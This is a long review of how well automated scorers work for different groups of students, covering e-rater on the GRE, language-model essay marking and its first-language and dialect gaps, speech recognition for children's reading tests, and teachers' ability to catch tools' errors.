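The GRE asked test takers for two essays, one taking a position on an issue and one criticising an argument. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) summarise their 2012 study in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*. For most groups, the average marks from e-rater, the automated scorer, and from human raters were almost identical. Test takers in mainland China were the main exception, averaging 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters on the issue essay. On the argument essay, African American test takers averaged 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*, a chapter in the same ETS volume, reports similar differences, of up to 0.60 standard deviations for China and 0.18 for African American test takers.

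First language alone cannot explain the Chinese result, because the gap was much smaller in Taiwan. Bridgeman and colleagues suggest that coaching schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorise long passages of correct, all-purpose English. Human raters mark down off-topic text, but e-rater could not detect it. The smaller gap on the argument essay, where memorised text is harder to use, supports this explanation.

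Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for causes in the features. The table shows average marks for issue essays from 2009 and 2010, taken from an early version of their study in the ETS volume.

| Group | Essays | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
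| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.03 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.03 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.07 |

Test takers in mainland China made more language errors than average, but they also wrote longer essays and scored higher on organisation and vocabulary. In a weighted sum, those strengths can make up for the errors. Human raters seemed to apply conditional rules instead. For example, a rater might decide that an essay without original ideas cannot get more than a 3, however well organised it is. Five experts re-marked 403 of the essays on which e-rater and the raters disagreed most. The researchers concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little credit for content.

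ETS responded by using e-rater only as a check. If e-rater's mark is within half a point of the human rater's, the human mark stands. Otherwise a second person marks the essay and ETS averages the two human marks. With this procedure, ETS found no group differences of concern, although it expected more than 40% of essays to need a second rater. The procedure saves money for an organisation that would otherwise pay two people to mark every essay. It would save no time for a teacher who marks alone, because the check works only if the teacher has marked the essay independently.

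### New questions and new institutions

Researchers call the essay question a prompt, and scoring answers to questions that were not in the training data is called cross-prompt scoring. They usually measure agreement with human raters by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) sets out in roughly this form:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ · Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ · Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

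N is the number of marks on the scale. Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that one rater gave mark i and the other gave mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two raters' marks were unrelated. A disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. Testing organisations commonly require at least 0.70 before they use a scorer. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) warns that QWK depends on the scale and on how the marks are distributed, so values from different tests are hard to compare.

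*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) includes a cross-prompt test. The scorer was Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model (one that anyone can download and run), further trained on 480 marked TOEFL essays answering two questions. This type of scorer had reached a QWK of 0.828 in an earlier test on essays answering the same two questions, but it reached 0.702 on 12,100 essays answering eight other questions.

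The drop of about 0.13 can't be attributed to the new questions alone, because the scoring scale also changed. The earlier test used marks in half-point steps, while the later one used three bands (low, medium and high), where an essay placed just across a boundary counts as an error. A study by Liu, Lu and Qi, which Gayed cites, may be a fairer comparison. They trained GPT models on 3,192 essays from the larger collection and reached 0.81 on the three-band scale for new essays answering the same eight questions. But they had almost seven times as many training essays, which could explain part of the advantage.

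Gayed describes the result as robust generalisation because agreement varied little among the eight questions, from 0.677 to 0.730. Agreement was no better for the two questions whose topics resembled the training questions. This shows that the scorer works about equally well on different unfamiliar questions of one type, since all eight asked the writer to argue for or against a statement. The type of task can matter more than the topic. When ETS tested a single version of e-rater on all GRE questions, its average marks differed too much from the human raters' on 37 argument questions but on only four issue questions.

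A classifier's errors can also grow when the question stays the same but the university changes. Fussell, Sundstrom and colleagues (2024), in *Applying machine learning models in multi-institutional studies can generate bias*, studied short survey answers in which physics students described what they had discussed with classmates. They trained a classifier based on BERT, an earlier language model, on 1,216 answers from one university to estimate how often students mentioned working in small groups. A year later they tested it there and at three other universities. The errors at one of the new universities followed the same pattern as at the original one, but at the other two they were generally larger. The same team labelled all the new answers, so a change of labellers cannot explain why the universities differed. But they labelled only 40 to 91 answers at each university, too few to show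 what caused the errors.

### Language models that nobody trained on local marks

A general chatbot is not fitted to one school's essays, so it seems to avoid these problems, but it has also learned little or nothing about how that school's raters apply the marking criteria. The teacher gives it the criteria and the essay, sometimes with a few marked examples, and its agreement with the raters is often modest.

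*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) tested current open-weight models without giving them any marked examples. None reached a QWK of 0.70, and larger or more expensive models did not reliably agree better with human raters. The paper also cites a synthesis of 65 studies in which agreement between language models and people ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a QWK of about 0.6 for overall marks from Llama-3.1-70B, another open-weight model. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so results from one institution may not apply at another.

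Like the exam predictions at the two German universities, these marks can rank work fairly well but be at the wrong levels. To correct this, *Close in Order, Off in Scale* averages the marks of the three best models, combines the average with essay length, and uses 100 essays marked by people to set the boundaries between marks. A correction like this is again partly like a trained scorer, since it depends on the 100 essays being similar to later ones and on length meaning the same thing for every group of students.

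### Gaps between groups of writers

In 2024, ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. According to The Hechinger Report, the model's scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters. The model scored essays by Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than human raters did (3.2 versus 4.3), and essays by White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower.

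One possible explanation is that GPT-4o rarely gave top marks. It gave three 6s, while the human raters gave 732. Asian American students had the highest human marks, so a shortage of top marks would affect them most. But if this were the whole explanation, the gap among the other three groups should also have been smaller where human marks were lower, and it was about the same for all three. Comparing students with the same human mark would better test whether the model scored Asian American students differently.

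In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to mark 5,592 essays from the same public collection, written by students in grades 6 to 12. Their instructions to the model included three marked examples. The QWK was 0.629 overall but only 0.456 to 0.606 on the six individual questions. Pooling essays from different questions can raise QWK by widening the spread of marks, so the overall figure overstates how well the model marks one class's answers to one question.

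In a separate session, the researchers asked GPT-4o to guess from each essay whether the writer was a native speaker of English. Among students whose background it guessed correctly, its marks were about 0.2 points further from the human marks for non-native writers than for native ones. Among the rest, its marks were slightly closer to the human marks for non-native writers. Gender made little difference. The study does not establish that the model penalises students it recognises as non-native, because the essays it recognises are probably those whose English differs most from a native speaker's, and such essays may be harder to mark for other reasons. The researchers also measured the size of the errors, which may include marks that were too high. Two-thirds of the 561 non-native writers had answered the same question, so the result depends heavily on one topic.

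Gayed's much larger sample had 1,100 essays from speakers of each of eleven languages. Within each band of human marks, the Gemma scorer gave speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points more than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The number of training essays from each language did not explain the difference. According to Gayed, the scorer may be biased, or the essays by speakers of European languages may have been better than others in the same band. Essays in the same band can differ in quality, since the medium band alone covers marks from 2.5 to 3.5.

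The study's data gives some support to the second explanation. The table shows seven of the eleven languages. The last column is the average difference, in standard deviations, between the scorer's marks for each group and its marks for all essays in the same band.

| First language | Essays that human raters put in the high band | Scorer's marks within bands |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
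| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The eleven language groups fall in nearly the same order in both columns (a rank correlation of about 0.96). If most German speakers write high-band essays, their medium-band essays are probably near the top of that band, and even a perfectly fair scorer would give them more than the band's average. The scorer could still be biased, because it might also favour features of writing that are common among speakers of some languages. Researchers would need the original half-point marks to separate these two explanations, and those marks are not in the public data.

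Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing the wording of each answer but not its content. The 180 constructed answers covered maths, programming and essays, with versions that had grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two language models gave the altered essays significantly lower marks, by 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations, despite instructions not to let style affect the mark. In maths and programming the differences were mostly not significant. A teacher might reasonably take marks off an essay for grammar, so the result is most worrying when the marking criteria are only about ideas. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* also found that models were strict on mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. It suggests that models may use an idealised native speaker as the standard when they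 don't know who the writer is.

The evidence on dialect is less direct. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which developers use to train chatbots to give answers people prefer. The models' agreement with human preferences was about 4% lower for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models favoured standard English continuations even after text in African American English. A model that favours standard English might well give lower marks to an essay written in the dialect, but neither study measured marks.

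Other studies found no such gaps. Yang and colleagues cite Yancey and others, who found that the accuracy of GPT-4's marks did not vary significantly by gender or first language. They also cite Schaller and others, who studied German secondary-school essays and trained scorers only on students with high or low cognitive ability. These scorers showed no bias but were much less accurate for students unlike those in the training data.

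### Ratings of classroom talk

Essays are common on the internet, so a language model has probably learned from many of them. Recordings of lessons are much rarer, partly because privacy laws protect children. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, argue that annotated classroom talk is effectively absent from these models' training text, which makes such talk a good test of how the models handle unfamiliar material.

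Hardy and Kim had 16 language models rate transcripts of maths lessons from grades 4 and 5 in four US school districts. The models rated seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher dealt with students' mistakes. Hardy and Kim compared these ratings with those of trained experts and with value-added scores, which estimate how much more a teacher's students learned in a year than similar students elsewhere. For each pair of lessons, they checked whether the model and the other measure put the same lesson first. They summarised the results with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair is in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

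The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' were not better at identifying the classes that learned more, and in many cases they gave higher ratings to classes that learned less. Combining several models often made the ratings even less consistent with learning, even when the researchers counted only lessons on which all the models in a group agreed. A school that gets the same rating from three chatbots should therefore not treat them as three independent opinions.

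Hardy and Kim estimate that the choice of model and instructions reliably accounts for only about 15% of the variation in error, and they suggest that the models' common training explains much of the rest. The estimate is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the effect of the instructions alone runs from 0 to 58%. The study also cannot isolate the effect of missing classroom data. The experts watched videos, while the models read only part of a transcript and could not use tone of voice or what students were doing. Value-added scores are also noisy and describe a teacher's whole year, not one lesson. The study is strong evidence that agreement among models does not make their ratings valid, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar data caused the errors.

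### What broad training helps with, and what it hides

A general model is likely to be less affected by dataset shift than a scorer trained on one set of essays, because it was trained on text by many kinds of writer on almost every topic a teacher might set. Gayed needed only 480 marked essays to get fairly steady results on eight new questions, and the engagement detectors based on language models also transferred well across platforms. Broad training probably helps more with unfamiliar topics than with a school's marking standard, because general text doesn't show what that school's teachers count as a 4.

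When a general model fails, it is harder to find out why. ETS knew which essays e-rater had learned from and could inspect each feature, so it was able to trace the high marks in mainland China to length, organisation and vocabulary. Johnson and Zhang could not explain GPT-4o's marks and called it a "huge black box". An open model is somewhat easier to study. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained one called XLNet to score essays and found information about students' demographic groups in its internal layers, as Yang and colleagues describe. But access to a model's internal values does not reveal its training data. Gayed could count the Korean and Spanish speakers who wrote the 480 marked essays, but not those who wrote the text Gemma had already learned from.

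Without that information, nobody can do the reweighting described at the start. Researchers also cannot easily tell whether a model was trained on the public essays they test it on, which could inflate its results. Companies also update their chatbots, so a scorer can get worse for a class even if the students and questions stay the same. Gayed cites a study by Pack and others in which agreement between language models and human raters fell between two dates.

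A school also cannot assume that a new scorer will have the same bias as an old one. e-rater gave test takers in mainland China higher marks than human raters did, and The Hechinger Report describes a BERT-based scorer that did the same for Asian American students. GPT-4o gave Asian American students lower marks. These groups and tests differ, but the results give little support for a general rule about which students automated scoring favours.

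### When the human marks are biased

Nearly all these studies treat human marks as correct. A simple model shows what happens if they are not:

human mark = quality of the essay + bias towards the writer's group + random error

Averaging human marks over many essays removes most of their random error but not their bias. Suppose raters mark essays in a certain dialect 0.3 points too low. If an automated scorer has learned to do the same, its average mark will match theirs, and a comparison with human marks will show no bias. A fair scorer will appear to mark the dialect 0.3 points too high.

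High agreement with human raters does not solve this problem. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* reports that, on issue essays, e-rater's marks correlated more strongly with a human rater's than two human raters' marks did with each other. This can happen because a trained scorer averages out the quirks of individual raters, but it also learns any bias they share. Ramineni and Williamson therefore asked whether e-rater, the human raters or both caused the gaps between groups. The memorised text in essays from mainland China is a good reason to trust the raters in that case. The gap of 0.2 points for African American test takers on the argument essay is harder to interpret, because e-rater may have undervalued their arguments or the raters may have been generous.

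*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) tried to detect bias in the human marks. On one essay question, a model predicted the marks with 81% accuracy from students' demographics alone. The paper takes this as a sign of very high bias, which goes too far because unequal schooling can produce real differences in writing, and high accuracy is easy to reach if most essays have the same mark. But the result does show that a scorer could match many of the human marks on that question by recognising students' demographics, without judging how well they write.

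Some tests of automated scoring do not depend on human marks. Jadhav's test with altered answers does not need a correct mark, because when two versions have the same content, any difference in their marks must come from the wording or from chance. ETS found that e-rater's marks were generally more closely related than human raters' marks to undergraduate grades and to scores on other parts of the GRE. But those measures can also be biased, and a student's grades partly reflect the judgement of other teachers.

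## Speech recognition for children learning to read

Schools use programs that score reading aloud to find young children who are struggling and to let children practise without an adult beside them. Such a program must first work out from a recording which words a child said, whereas an essay scorer already has the student's words. If the program gets a word wrong, it can record the error as the child's reading mistake.

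### From a recording to a reading score

In *KIRA*, Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues (2026) describe a screening tool they built at Berkeley for kindergarten to second grade. The child reads a passage into a microphone, and a speech recogniser transcribes the recording. The tool then finds the longest series of words that occurs in both the transcript and the printed passage, in the same order. Printed words in that series count as correct. Any other printed word counts as skipped, and any other word in the transcript counts as extra, but a skipped word next to an extra one counts as a single misread word. The tool therefore classifies every printed word as read correctly or not, and a false positive is a correctly read word that it marks as a mistake.

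Many tools then report words correct per minute. The *Scoring Procedure* for a 2018 national reading study by the US National Center for Education Statistics gives the example of 20 correct words in 40 seconds, or 30 words correct per minute.

Researchers usually judge the recogniser itself by its word error rate, which compares its transcript with a careful human transcript of what the child said:

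word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. Added words can push the rate above 100%.

Suppose the page reads "The little dog ran to the old barn", and two children read it aloud.

| | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| Child says | The little dog ran to the old barn | The little dog ran to the old bran |
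| Recogniser's transcript | The little dug ran the old barn and | The little dog ran to the old barn |
| Word error rate | 3/8 = 37.5% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Child's real mistakes | None | One misread word |
| Mistakes on the record | One misread, one skipped, one extra | None |

If the first child took six seconds, the correct score is 80 words per minute, but the tool reports 60. The word error rate is much lower for the second child, but the tool misses that child's only reading mistake. A low word error rate does not guarantee an accurate reading score, because the word error rate compares the transcript with the child's speech, while the reading score compares the transcript with the page.

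### Why recognisers do worse on children

Most speech recognisers were trained mainly on adult speech. The throat and mouth act roughly like a tube closed at one end, whose lowest resonance is the speed of sound divided by four times its length. That is about 500 Hz for an adult's 17 cm tract and about 700 Hz for a young child's 12 cm tract. The resonances of the throat and mouth distinguish one vowel from another, so a child's vowel can resemble a different vowel in an adult's voice. Children's smaller vocal folds also give them a higher pitch.

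Children's pronunciation also varies more than adults'. A six-year-old may say "wain" for "rain", then say it differently a minute later. Beginning readers hesitate, restart words and sound them out, as in "buh-buh-bear", an example from Dong and colleagues. The difference in voices is a covariate shift, while "wain" for "rain" involves concept shift, because the same sounds stand for a different word.

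*Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) reports that models trained only on adults often failed to recognize children's speech as speech. A reading tool using such a model would probably record the missed speech as skipped words.

### Error rates by grade

In *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025) tested several public speech recognisers on recordings of nearly 1,000 American children reading set text. The table shows word error rates for two of them, wav2vec 2.0 and a small version of OpenAI's widely used Whisper. Neither had further training on children's speech.

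| Grade | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 84.6% | 66.8% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 42.4% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 30.4% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 22.3% |

More than half of Whisper's errors in kindergarten were extra words the children had not said. Error rates rose again in grade 6, to 30.3% for Whisper, a rise that age cannot easily explain. No recogniser left out any words from grade 6 onwards, so the older children may have read different material, perhaps mostly single words. Singh and colleagues found that the number of words in a recording affected accuracy about as strongly as age did, and more strongly than background noise or pronunciation.

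A screening tool therefore has to work at the ages where recognition is worst. These figures are for small, general-purpose recognisers, though, and developers can build much more accurate ones with recordings of children.

### Further training on children's recordings

Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large general collection and training it further on new examples. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Parakeet, a speech recogniser from Nvidia, on about 17,500 recordings of children. Its word error rate on other recordings from the same collection fell from 13.9% to 8.8%. A model about half the size did almost as well, which the researchers take as a sign that more data would now help more than a larger model.

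Without further training, Whisper's large version had an error rate of 38.1% in the same test. Singh and colleagues measured only 21.6% for the small version on the same collection, so how researchers prepare the recordings and transcripts clearly affects the result. Dong and colleagues describe the collection as a proxy for the children their tool is meant for, and they have not yet tested the whole tool in classrooms.

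*Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, tested how far the benefit of further training extends. The researchers fine-tuned recognisers on about eight hours of speech by children aged 7 to 11, then tested them on similar, quiet recordings and on noisier recordings of children at an early stage of learning to read. The table shows word error rates.

| Recogniser | Quiet recordings | Noisy recordings |
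|---|---|---|
| Whisper large, no further training | 16.9% | 77.6% |
| Whisper medium, fine-tuned | 5.5% | 70.4% |
| Parakeet, no further training | 17.9% | 99.9% |
| Parakeet, fine-tuned | 6.2% | 72.6% |

Fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of the errors on the quiet recordings, which were like the training data, but left the error rate on the noisy ones at 70% or more. Some of the same children may appear in both the training and the test recordings, which would make the quiet results somewhat too favourable. The noisy recordings also consist mostly of single words, which give a recogniser no context, and include many broken or spelled-out attempts. The study cannot show which of these differences raised the error rate most, but a first-grade classroom is likely to have all of them.

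Lathouwers and colleagues also counted a recording as correctly read only if the transcript matched the printed text exactly. They designed this rule to find transcripts that needed no checking, but it shows what would happen if a tool marked every mismatch as a reading mistake.

| Fine-tuned Whisper medium | Quiet recordings | Noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly read, according to people | 720 | 1,280 |
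| Accepted by the rule | 651 | 424 |
| Accepted although misread | 11 | 3 |
| Rejected by the rule | 899 | 1,919 |
| Rejected although correctly read | 80 | 859 |

When the rule accepted a recording, it was almost always right, even in noise. But in the noisy set it rejected two-thirds of the correct readings, and 45% of its rejections were wrong. *An ASR-Based Tutor for Learning to Read* (2023), about a Dutch tutoring project for first-graders, warns that too many false rejections frustrate children and make the tutor less credible.

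### When the recogniser corrects the child

In the earlier example, the recogniser wrote "barn" for a child who said "bran". A simplified version of Bayes' rule explains why:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) · P(words)

The first factor on the right measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely they are as language. If "bran" fits the sound three times better but "barn" is fifty times more likely after "ran to the old", then "barn" is about seventeen times more probable overall. Whisper does not calculate the two factors separately, but it learned from ordinary text as well as sound and similarly favours likely sentences. This helps with dictation, where the speaker wants the sensible word, but in a reading test it corrects the mistakes that the teacher needs to know about.

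*Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on recordings of 71 Dutch pupils aged 6 to 13. Whisper's word error rate was 9.4%, but it detected only 31% of the reading mistakes, and only 54% of the mistakes it flagged were real. Because children misread about 8% of words in such recordings, a program that ignored the audio and output the text of the page would have a word error rate of about 8% and detect no mistakes.

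Whisper accepts a written prompt that influences the style of its transcript. When Gao and colleagues used the story with a few invented mistakes as the prompt, the word error rate rose to 13.1%. Unrelated sentences full of invented mistakes lowered it to 8.1% and raised the share of mistakes caught to 65%. They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare Whisper's output with the page and with the transcript from a second recogniser that relies more on sound. The combined system caught 70% of the mistakes, and 76% of its flags were right.

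Fine-tuning can also help here. Of the quiet Dutch recordings that the original Whisper transcribed as matching the page, one in five contained a misreading. With the medium version, fine-tuned on transcripts that kept the children's errors, the proportion fell to fewer than one in fifty. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Children's Reading Assessment with Disfluency-aware Language Models* (Vidal, Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach with Spanish-speaking children, adding hesitations and false starts to the word sequences that the recogniser considers.

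Dong and colleagues use a second recogniser that identifies individual sounds, because a child can say "dog" with the wrong vowel and still get full credit from the first. Even after fine-tuning, the second recogniser's error rate on sounds was 23%, so a teacher should be cautious about any single sound it marks as wrong.

### Dialects and second-language accents

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from adults. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* describes a 2020 study in which Koenecke and others tested five commercial recognisers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. In over 20% of samples from Black speakers, at least half the words were wrong, compared with under 2% of samples from White speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so a fixed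 text, such as the page in a reading test, does not by itself remove the problem.

The gap was much smaller in a later test on children. *An Equitable Framework for Automatically Assessing Children's Oral Narrative Language Abilities* (Johnson, Veeramani and colleagues, 2023) used existing recordings of 184 pupils in grades 3 to 8 around Atlanta retelling a story. Whisper's word error rate was 26.8% for speakers of African American English and 25.4% for the other pupils. Some of the other pupils had Southern features in their speech, so Whisper may have done poorly on both dialects.

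A separate program then sorted the stories into five score bands. It chose the right band for 94% of the speakers of African American English and 99% of the others. The difference was almost the same when people transcribed the stories instead of Whisper, so most of it came from the scoring program. A tool can therefore recognise two groups' words about equally well and still score one group less accurately.

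Whisper's error rates differed more by disability. They were 21.1% for children without reading or language disorders, 26.8% for those with only a reading disorder, and 34.5% for those with both. Each group had only 27 to 60 children, but a reading screener's accuracy matters most for children with these disorders.

Commercial tools are harder to judge because, according to Dong and colleagues, their makers have not disclosed enough about how they train or test them. Amira Learning's *Delivering Equity* (2026) gives some figures for Amira, a reading test and tutor used across the United States. The company trained it on more than 100,000 hours of children's speech, half of them from schools where over three-quarters of students are students of colour. It also told the people labelling reading errors to ignore differences due to accent. This addresses concept shift in the labels, but Amira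 still does not fully discount accent features that are indistinguishable from reading errors. For example, a child who reads "walked" as "walk" may have missed the ending or may normally pronounce the word that way. In the 2018 national study, dialect and second-language pronunciations were accepted if the child used them consistently.

In spring 2026, Amira Learning compared its program with human scorers on 1,827 readings in seven Texas schools. The program and the scorers agreed on 97.2% of words for native English speakers and 95.8% for other children. Disagreements were therefore 50% more common for the second group. The company calls the difference noise, but chance is an unlikely explanation with almost 300,000 words. The second group may have misread more words, and misread words are harder to score. Amira's own staff ran the study with the district, and its chief AI scientist reviewed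 the results, although the company describes the study as independent.

The percentages are also high partly because children misread few words. Cohen's kappa, which is like the QWK used for essay scores but counts every disagreement equally, was about 0.70 overall. Amira and the human scorers disagreed on 3.1% of words, so a kappa of 0.70 implies that they would have disagreed on about 10% by chance. If both marked the same number of words wrong, each marked about 5%. As with rare dropouts, a program that never flagged anything would then have agreed with people about 95% of the time. On the same rough assumption, Amira caught about seven in ten of the mistakes that people marked.

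Amira Learning also reports correlations of at least 0.99 between its words-per-minute scores and human scores in every group. But these correlations would not reveal a constant penalty, because a program could take ten words per minute off every English learner's score without changing the correlation within that group.

The company's other main argument is that New Mexico's previous test, which used a keyboard, flagged 54% of English learners as struggling readers, while Amira flagged 40%. The tests also differ in content and scoring, so this comparison cannot show whether Amira recognises those children's words accurately. Comparing Amira's scores with careful human scores for the same New Mexico children would be more informative.

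### What a teacher can hear

A teacher who sits beside a child can compare the tool's marks with what the child says. The teacher may notice that the tool counts quiet words as skipped, records two extra words for "buh-buh-bear", or always marks the same word ending as wrong. The teacher may also catch a wrong guess that the tool accepted because it resembled the printed word.

Even an accurate fluency score hides all of this. Suppose a child reads 100 words in a minute and misreads six. If the tool catches three of the mistakes and wrongly marks three other words, it reports 94 words correct per minute, which is right. But the child read half the words on the tool's list of mistakes correctly, so a teacher who used the list to plan practice would spend time on words the child already knows.

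Because errors can cancel in this way, an imperfect recogniser can still measure fluency fairly well. *Can ASR generate valid measures of child reading fluency?* (Harmsen, van Hout and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 measures of phrasing, smoothness and pace from automatic and human transcripts of 131 Dutch readers. Lathouwers and colleagues cite this work as evidence that recognisers with word error rates above 10% can still be useful for estimating fluency. In the 2018 national study, automatic and human counts of correct words had an average correlation of 0.96. That supports using the total to follow progress, but it is weak evidence that the tool marked the right words.

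Teachers make mistakes too, but in the available comparison people were more accurate than software. In *High Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Word Scores* (2019), people who scored children live agreed with careful scoring from recordings on 97% to 99% of words, compared with 73% to 94% for the software of the time. Dialect may also affect people's judgments. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which children who spoke minority dialects were more likely to be rated low in language ability, so a teacher who does not know a child's dialect may agree with the software when it marks a word incorrectly.

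A recording lets the teacher check a doubtful mark later, and Amira flags poor-quality audio for teachers to review. But recordings of children's voices raise privacy concerns. KUNM's *Amid parent backlash, APS keeps AI reading program with changes* (August 2026) reported that Albuquerque's schools would keep using Amira but make fewer voice recordings and delete more data. Willis's *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment's future* (2026) reported that the Las Cruces district announced that earlier recordings had been deleted, while parents and board members were questioning the test's reliability. Without the recording, a teacher who doubts a score has to ask the child to read again, and the child may not make the same mistakes.

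## How well teachers judge whether a tool fits their students

A teacher listening to a child read can hear when the software marks a word wrongly, but with most other tools, teachers have less evidence of errors. They have to decide whether to adopt a tool, which means estimating how well it will work on students it has not yet scored. They also have to decide whether to trust a single output, such as a flag on one student, and when to stop using the tool because its errors have become too common or too serious.

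One reason to rely on teachers' judgment is that they know things the data leaves out. A log of video clicks doesn't show that a student works from a textbook at home, and a quiet student may get the same engagement score as a bored one. Teachers also notice many errors within days, long before anyone audits the tool. But they have little time, rarely see the training data and often have no training in statistics. They may also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly.

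### Predicting who will fail a course

In *Characterizing Algorithmic Performance in Machine Learning for Education*, Galici (2024) compared teachers' predictions with those of a neural network that predicted which students would fail a linear algebra course at a European university. Galici and three colleagues first published this work in 2023. The model used more than 40 measures of how students worked with the course's videos and online quizzes. Of the 292 students, 40% failed. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on students who passed and on students who failed, was 73%.

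Sixty university teachers, recruited online, each judged six of the students. They saw only four charts per student, covering time spent online, videos watched ahead of schedule, pauses in videos and quiz results. Each chart had lines showing the averages for students who passed and students who failed.

Galici chose the students according to how well the model had classified them. Of the six that each teacher saw, the model had been right with high confidence about two, wrong with low confidence about two, and wrong with high confidence about two. Its accuracy on these six was therefore one in three by design, so it means little that the teachers did better. Which of its errors they caught is more useful to know.

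The teachers would have corrected the model's confident errors more often when it wrongly predicted failure than when it wrongly predicted a pass. When the model confidently predicted failure for a student who passed, 56% to 83% of teachers, depending on the student, correctly predicted a pass. When it confidently predicted a pass for a student who failed, only 40% of teachers predicted the failure. For students who failed, teachers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

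The teachers also misjudged some students the model had got right. They agreed with its confident, correct predictions 58% of the time for students who passed and 79% for students who failed, or about 69% on average. If they were right half the time about students the model got wrong, their balanced accuracy over the whole course would be about 0.73 × 69% + 0.27 × 50% = 64%, somewhat below the model's 73%. The estimate is rough, partly because the study left out students the model was right but unsure about.

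But these teachers had never met the students. When Galici asked what else they wanted to know, they often mentioned work in class, earlier grades and personal circumstances, much of which a student's own teacher already knows. One student who passed had skipped the voluntary quizzes, and only 8% of the teachers who saw that student's charts predicted the pass. One of those teachers guessed that the student was self-confident and found the course easy, which a short conversation could have confirmed. The study tests how well teachers read charts, and probably underestimates how well they judge their own students. It also covers only 24 students, with about 15 teachers judging each.

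Research on radiologists supports the idea that such background matters. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance, while AI predictions on average did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Teachers could easily treat a dropout flag the same way. If a student's absences already worry a teacher, a high-risk flag based on those absences adds little new evidence, but the teacher may take it as independent confirmation.

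### Correcting a wrong mark

Official calls for a "human in the loop" assume that someone will correct a tool's mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the suggestion came from either an algorithm or a human colleague.

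The teachers then gave their own mark. In the harsh case, it was on average 1.39 points from the fair mark when the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.59 points when it supposedly came from an algorithm. Accepting the suggested 5 would have left a gap of 3 points, so on average the teachers removed only about half of the error, although they had a list of the right and wrong answers in front of them.

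Using a regression, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 22%, or 0.30 points. The simple difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or 14%. By either measure, most of the gap was also present when the suggested mark was attributed to a colleague, so the suggestion may have mattered more than the AI label. The experiment cannot confirm this, because no teachers marked the work without a suggestion. Two other experiments in the AEA RCT Registry, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* and *Teacher Biases and AI*, include a group of teachers who mark without one.

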